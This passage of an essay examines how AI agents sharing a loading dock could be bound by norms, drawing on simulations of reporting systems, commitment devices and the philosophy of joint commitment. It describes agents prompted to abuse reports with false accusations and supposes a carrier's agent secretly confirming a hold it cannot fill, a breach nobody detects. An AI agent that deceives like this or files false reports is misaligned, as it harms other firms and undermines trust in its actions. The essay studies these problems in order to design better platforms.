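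Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how many bad agents it removed relative to good ones. A score of 1 means that it did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the scores for the badly trained agents and for agents with an explicit prompt to abuse the reports:

| What the platform does | Marketing, badly trained | Chatbots, badly trained | Fishery, badly trained | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
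|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checks reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also removes false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Uses reliability, equal weight | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Uses reliability, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

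Removing false reporters worked best against agents that lied constantly, but did worse than chance in one setting. The escalating system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings that Ye and Steinhardt tested, so it looks like the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kinds of agents will join. The evidence comes from simulations in which all the agents in a population started from one developer's model, and no agent tried to deceive the checker itself.

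The agents also couldn't leave and come back. On an open platform, an agent with a reliability of 0.03 might register under a new name and start again with a reliability of two thirds. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues point out that fines may be impossible to collect for the same reason. They propose that the system charge everyone an access fee and use the money to pay agents to watch for breaches. They show that in some cases this leaves no breaches in equilibrium.

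Enforcing a norm seems to influence agents more than stating it does. *Learning to Behave* (Bojja and E, 2026) found that telling language-model agents about norms worked like cheap talk, while combining the norms with occasional, clearly explained enforcement brought some improvement. But penalties can teach agents to follow a rule whatever its merits. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents to forage where one kind of berry was poisonous. The agents learned to avoid it better when other agents punished eating it, and better still when agents also punished eating a harmless berry, because the extra rule gave them more practice in enforcement.

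An agent under such a system is bound in that it faces a penalty, and it has a reason to comply if it wants what the platform can take away. Ghoroghi notes that sanctions don't influence an agent that doesn't value what the institution controls. If the carrier has already decided to stop using the dock on Friday, the threat of removal gives its agent little reason to comply on Thursday.

### Locked into cooperation

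A commitment device can keep an agent to its plan even when breaking it would pay. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, begin with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also describes a version of the dock problem. Suppose the carrier and the retailer each either release an idle slot or overrun, and the numbers are hours that each loses, with the carrier's first:

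| | Retailer releases | Retailer overruns |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier releases** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Carrier overruns** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The carrier does better by overrunning whether the retailer releases (0 instead of −1) or overruns (−2 instead of −3). The same is true for the retailer, so both overrun and each loses two hours, although each would lose only one if both released.

One remedy is a contract under which the software takes the equivalent of $t$ hours from an agent that overruns and gives it to an agent that releases. If $t$ is greater than 1, each agent does best by releasing, whatever the other does. If the other releases, overrunning yields $-t$, which is worse than the −1 from releasing. If the other overruns, releasing yields $-3 + t$, which is better than the −2 from overrunning.

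Zhu and colleagues use no payments and divide each round into three stages. First, each agent proposes an action for itself. Each then sees both proposals and decides whether to commit to them. In the third stage, if both have committed, the environment carries out the proposals and neither agent can do anything else. If either has refused, both choose their actions freely.

Suppose both have proposed to release. If the retailer commits, the carrier gets −1 by committing too and −2 by refusing, because a refusal leaves both free and both then overrun. If the retailer refuses, the carrier's answer makes no difference. The carrier therefore has a reason to commit and no reason to refuse, and the same is true of the retailer. Proposing to overrun wouldn't help the carrier, because the retailer would then do better to refuse.

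In the experiments, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, but when they had no mutual commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to nearly zero. Zhu and colleagues also tried a contract-based method, which failed to find a payment scheme both agents would accept, although suitable schemes exist.

A second game shows the absence of obligation more clearly. If one agent gives way and the other doesn't, the first loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both or neither give way, both get 0. Neither would give way in a single round, but over two rounds they can take turns, and each gains 1 in total. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to do this when they could commit to several rounds at once. Now suppose the commitment device fails after the first round. The agent that has just gained 2 will refuse to give way. If two people had agreed to take turns, the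 one who gave way first would have a strong complaint. These agents learned only which proposals and actions bring reward, so nothing in their design represents the missing turn as something one owes the other.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers more advanced agents that could prove their commitments to each other, for example by letting others inspect their internal workings. Such an agent might commit to accepting half of a disputed resource if the other side makes a compatible demand. It might also commit to demanding at least half and fighting otherwise, which would lead to a fight with a rival that has locked in a demand for 70%.

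An agent can use a commitment device to bind itself to fight without being obligated to the other side to do so. If the device broke and the agent didn't carry out its threat, the other side would have no grounds for complaint.

### Gilbert's reply: pressure without standing

According to Stahl, Gilbert argues that personal commitments to a norm can't explain why anyone has the standing to exert "punitive pressure" on those who break it. This objection applies to all four routes, because a mismatch, a cancelled hold, a removal or a locked action can change what an agent does without explaining who was entitled to bring about the change.

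In Ye and Steinhardt's first experiment, a report is enough to remove an agent, so true and false accusations exert the same pressure. Their better systems distinguish the two by checking whether the accused broke a rule, but they don't check whether the accuser had standing to complain or whether someone with standing had already excused the breach. At the dock, an outsider could report the carrier's overrun after the retailer had agreed to it, and a system that checked only the time would uphold the report.

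A defender of mere compliance can fix this by having the platform list who may report, who may excuse and who must hear an appeal. Gilbert could then ask what entitles the platform to apply the list. If the firms accepted its terms, that entitlement rests partly on an agreement, though one between the firms and the platform rather than between the agents. If the firms never accepted them, the platform may still be right to use its power, just as someone may lock a gate to stop strangers driving across a playground. So her reply identifies a real difference between pressure and standing, but it doesn't show that the agents at a dock need standing toward one another.

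### Respect for the people who support a norm

On Laura Valentini's account, a norm can bind people who never joined a joint commitment. Her *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), as Stahl explains it, holds that a social norm exists when people widely and publicly accept a rule. To accept it, they must believe that people ought to follow it and robustly intend it to serve as a general standard. Respecting people includes respecting the commitments that are central to their agency, so others have a moral obligation to follow the norm, but only if the commitments behind it are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them isn't too burdensome. Other considerations can still outweigh the obligation.

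The account easily covers newcomers. A visitor to a foreign country hasn't committed herself to its customs, but she should still respect them. Valentini also finds it odd to tell someone who jumps a queue that they have violated "our joint commitment", since they might fairly reply that they don't know of any such commitment. Similarly, the brewery might have to respect the ten-minute limit because people at the dock support it.

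But it isn't clear that any *people* support the limit. Three agents adopted it in a channel, and the managers may never have heard of it. If they haven't, its only supporters are software. On this account, the limit would then have moral force only if an agent's support expresses an authentic commitment that is central to its agency. It's hard to see how a ten-minute limit could be central to the agent if a supplier can replace the carrier's model overnight with one that prefers twenty minutes.

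Counting software as supporters would also let firms manufacture moral reasons. A carrier that wanted thirty-minute holds could start ten thousand copies of an agent that each sincerely affirmed that thirty minutes was right. Nobody should have to respect the longer limit because of those copies. Valentini's requirement of authenticity could exclude them, but applying it would require an account of what makes an artificial agent's commitment authentic. If future agents had commitments that mattered to them as people's do, it would be arbitrary to ignore those commitments just because the agents ran on computers.

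The managers' own commitments are a better basis for the ten-minute limit today. Even if the managers don't know about the limit, they may care that firms at the dock keep to whatever their agents work out. The brewery would then owe the managers some respect for the limit. This obligation is between firms or their staff, so it doesn't depend on whether software can owe anything.

Stahl thinks Valentini's account makes a norm too much like a collection of personal preferences. He imagines giving a talk at a university where several colleagues each think that speakers should wear ties. Their views give him little reason to change how he dresses, even if they discover that they agree. But if they have a shared norm about ties, he has at least a weak obligation to wear one. Members of a group also seem to have a special standing to criticise each other. If a family's norm is to phone each other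 on birthdays, a sister can criticise her brother for forgetting to phone their cousin in a way that an outsider with equally strong views about birthdays can't.

Another of Stahl's examples fits software well. Doctoral candidates at his university must address each examiner as "highly learned opponent". He finds this slightly silly and suspects that his colleagues do too, but they all still teach and expect it. Each would gladly drop the norm if the others did. The dock agents might similarly follow the limit, enforce it and accept criticism under it, without any independent attachment to it. Valentini would have trouble explaining why anyone should respect such a norm, because it isn't central to anybody's agency. Under Stahl's conditions, it can be a joint commitment and so give members standing against each other. But he explains much of the moral importance of joint commitments by the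 identities they sustain, such as being an academic, and no agent's identity depends on a limit for loading slots.

### A breach that nobody detects

Suppose the carrier's agent clicks "confirm" at minute nine although it has no driver, intending to cancel later if it can't find one. All three agents had understood that this breaks the rule, but the log shows a properly confirmed hold, and the retailer never finds out.

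On a platform that relies on penalties, the agent's incentive to comply depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. If the extra time is worth 15 euros to the carrier, the penalty is 40 euros and the platform detects one such trick in four, the expected penalty is only 10 euros. At that detection rate, the trick remains profitable until the penalty reaches 60 euros. A device that blocks unconfirmed holds doesn't prevent the trick, because the click counts as confirmation. A Lewis convention is more robust when the agents need to coordinate, since an agent that secretly departs from it usually harms itself. It offers little protection here, because the carrier gains from the trick and the others don't know they should respond.

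On Gilbert's account, if the carrier's agent was party to a joint commitment, it has broken that commitment whether or not anyone knows. The retailer has the standing to rebuke it but doesn't know that it has a reason to. For Valentini, too, a secret breach can fail to respect the people who support the norm. Neither account gets the retailer's truck loaded, but an obligation does give the carrier's side a reason to admit the trick and make amends if it comes to light later. Under a system of penalties alone, the carrier would have no such reason, since it would merely have escaped a penalty.

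### A case that nobody foresaw

Suppose the "confirm" button stops working for an hour while the rest of the software runs normally. No agent can confirm anything, so under the rule as written, every hold becomes a breach after ten minutes.

Regimentation would do the most damage, because the software would cancel the slots of trucks already on the road. Reporting would also go wrong, because each agent could accurately report the others, and a checker that applied the norm literally would uphold the reports, raise the reporters' reliability and remove honest agents. Zhu and colleagues' device would adapt if the agents made new proposals every round, but not if they had fixed the whole afternoon in advance. A convention would leave each agent to guess how past practice applies to an outage, and agents from different developers may well guess differently, as they did in the game with the light.

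Valentini's account focuses on what the norm's supporters care about. If the managers want to prevent idle slots, they have no reason to want the outage to empty the dock, and someone can phone them to ask. Software that accepted only the norm's wording about ten minutes may have no further purpose to ask about.

Gilbert's account doesn't determine whether the limit covers the outage either, and the three agents might disagree about it. But on her account the parties can settle the matter, because they made the rule and can suspend it together, which takes one proposal and two replies. A platform with a good appeals procedure could do the same if somebody were on duty to run it. In a channel between firms, where no platform has that authority, the agents or their principals would have to settle it among themselves.
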